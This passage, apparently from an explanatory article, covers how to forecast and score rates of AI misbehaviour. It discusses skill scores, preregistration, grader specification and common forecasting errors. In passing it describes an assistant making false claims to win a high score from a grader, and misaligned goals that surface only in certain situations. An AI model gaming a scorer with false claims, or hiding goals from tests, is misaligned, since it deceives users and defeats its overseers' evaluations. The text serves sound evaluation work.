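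Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The forum post adds that the Hugging Face attack had made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment wouldn't arise without deliberate training. Forecasters should revise their ratings in response to evidence, but nobody can score the word "low" against outcomes. A numerical range, even a wide one, would show readers how much the attack changed Anthropic's estimate.

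### Judging the forecast

A combined forecast should do better than simply repeating the previous rate. One measure of the improvement is

skill = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score),

for scores where lower is better. For the Brier scores of Chen and colleagues' combined forecaster and of always saying 25%, the skill is 1 − 0.134/0.174, or 23%. For rare behaviour, the total log score is the better one to use.

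One outcome can't show whether the weights were sensible; that takes a record of many similar forecasts. Suppose the publisher's assistant writes another 100,000 replies. If 30 contain false claims, the forecast of 144 scores 67 points worse than the old rate of 30. If 600 do, it scores about 830 points better. Even with perfectly chosen weights, the forecaster would score worse than the old rate four times in five, but better on average.

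That record should give separate scores for behaviours that changed and behaviours that didn't, since a method can do well on one group and badly on the other, as replay did with GPT-5.4. Grouping behaviours by forecast change as well as actual change also helps.

Registering forecasts before anyone sees the outcomes prevents a lot of self-deception. Williams and colleagues fixed their measurement window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release, and registered a comparison between replay and rates estimated from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Their forecasts from before the release gave p = 0.13, and the improved forecasts they registered afterwards gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting it gave p = 0.047, which they say shouldn't count as confirmation even though it is below 0.05. A registration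 should therefore include the baseline's figures and the code that produces them, and somebody should check both before the outcomes arrive.

The forecaster should specify the grader at the same time, including its instructions and the version of the model that runs it. *Forecast-Dojo* recommends that when a question names a source or measurement, forecasters consider what that source is likely to show. Here the source is the grader, so the forecast should account for the grader's likely mistakes.

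### Common faults

A reference class chosen after the result is usually suspiciously detailed. "Fact-checking assistants with a scorer that rewards searches" is a reasonable class if the forecaster wrote it down before the trial. If it first appears after five false claims, with "on political topics, in the evening" added, the forecaster has probably built the class from a description of those failures. Readers can check by asking for the dated forecast and the other classes the forecaster considered.

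If a forecaster revises the goal after every miss, the explanations will look better than the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster predicts that the assistant will make false claims in the trial to get a high score, but it makes none. The forecaster then decides that the assistant wanted a high score but feared an audit. That might be true, but it is a new hypothesis and should start with a modest weight. The forecaster should also keep a record of each version's forecasting score, so that revising the goal doesn't erase the miss.

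An average can hide a rare context where the behaviour is common. A rate of 30 false claims per 100,000 replies could mean a rate of 10 per 100,000 in 99% of replies and 2,010 per 100,000 in the other 1%, which might all be answers to medical questions. Clustered failures are a sign of such a context. In a sample of 100,000 replies, about 20 of the 30 false claims would come from the same 1,000 replies. Similarly, Anthropic admits in the February report that its case against dangerous goals is weaker for goals that appear only in certain situations, because it depends more on which situations Anthropic tests.

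People also mistake test results for deployment rates. The mistake is easy to spot when the percentages are implausibly high, as they often are, but converting them into realistic rates doesn't always make them accurate. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each kind of harmful content, using three earlier models' results on Challenging Prompts and their rates in real use. GPT-5.4 failed none of the tests for non-violent wrongdoing, so the formula gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given 13.3.
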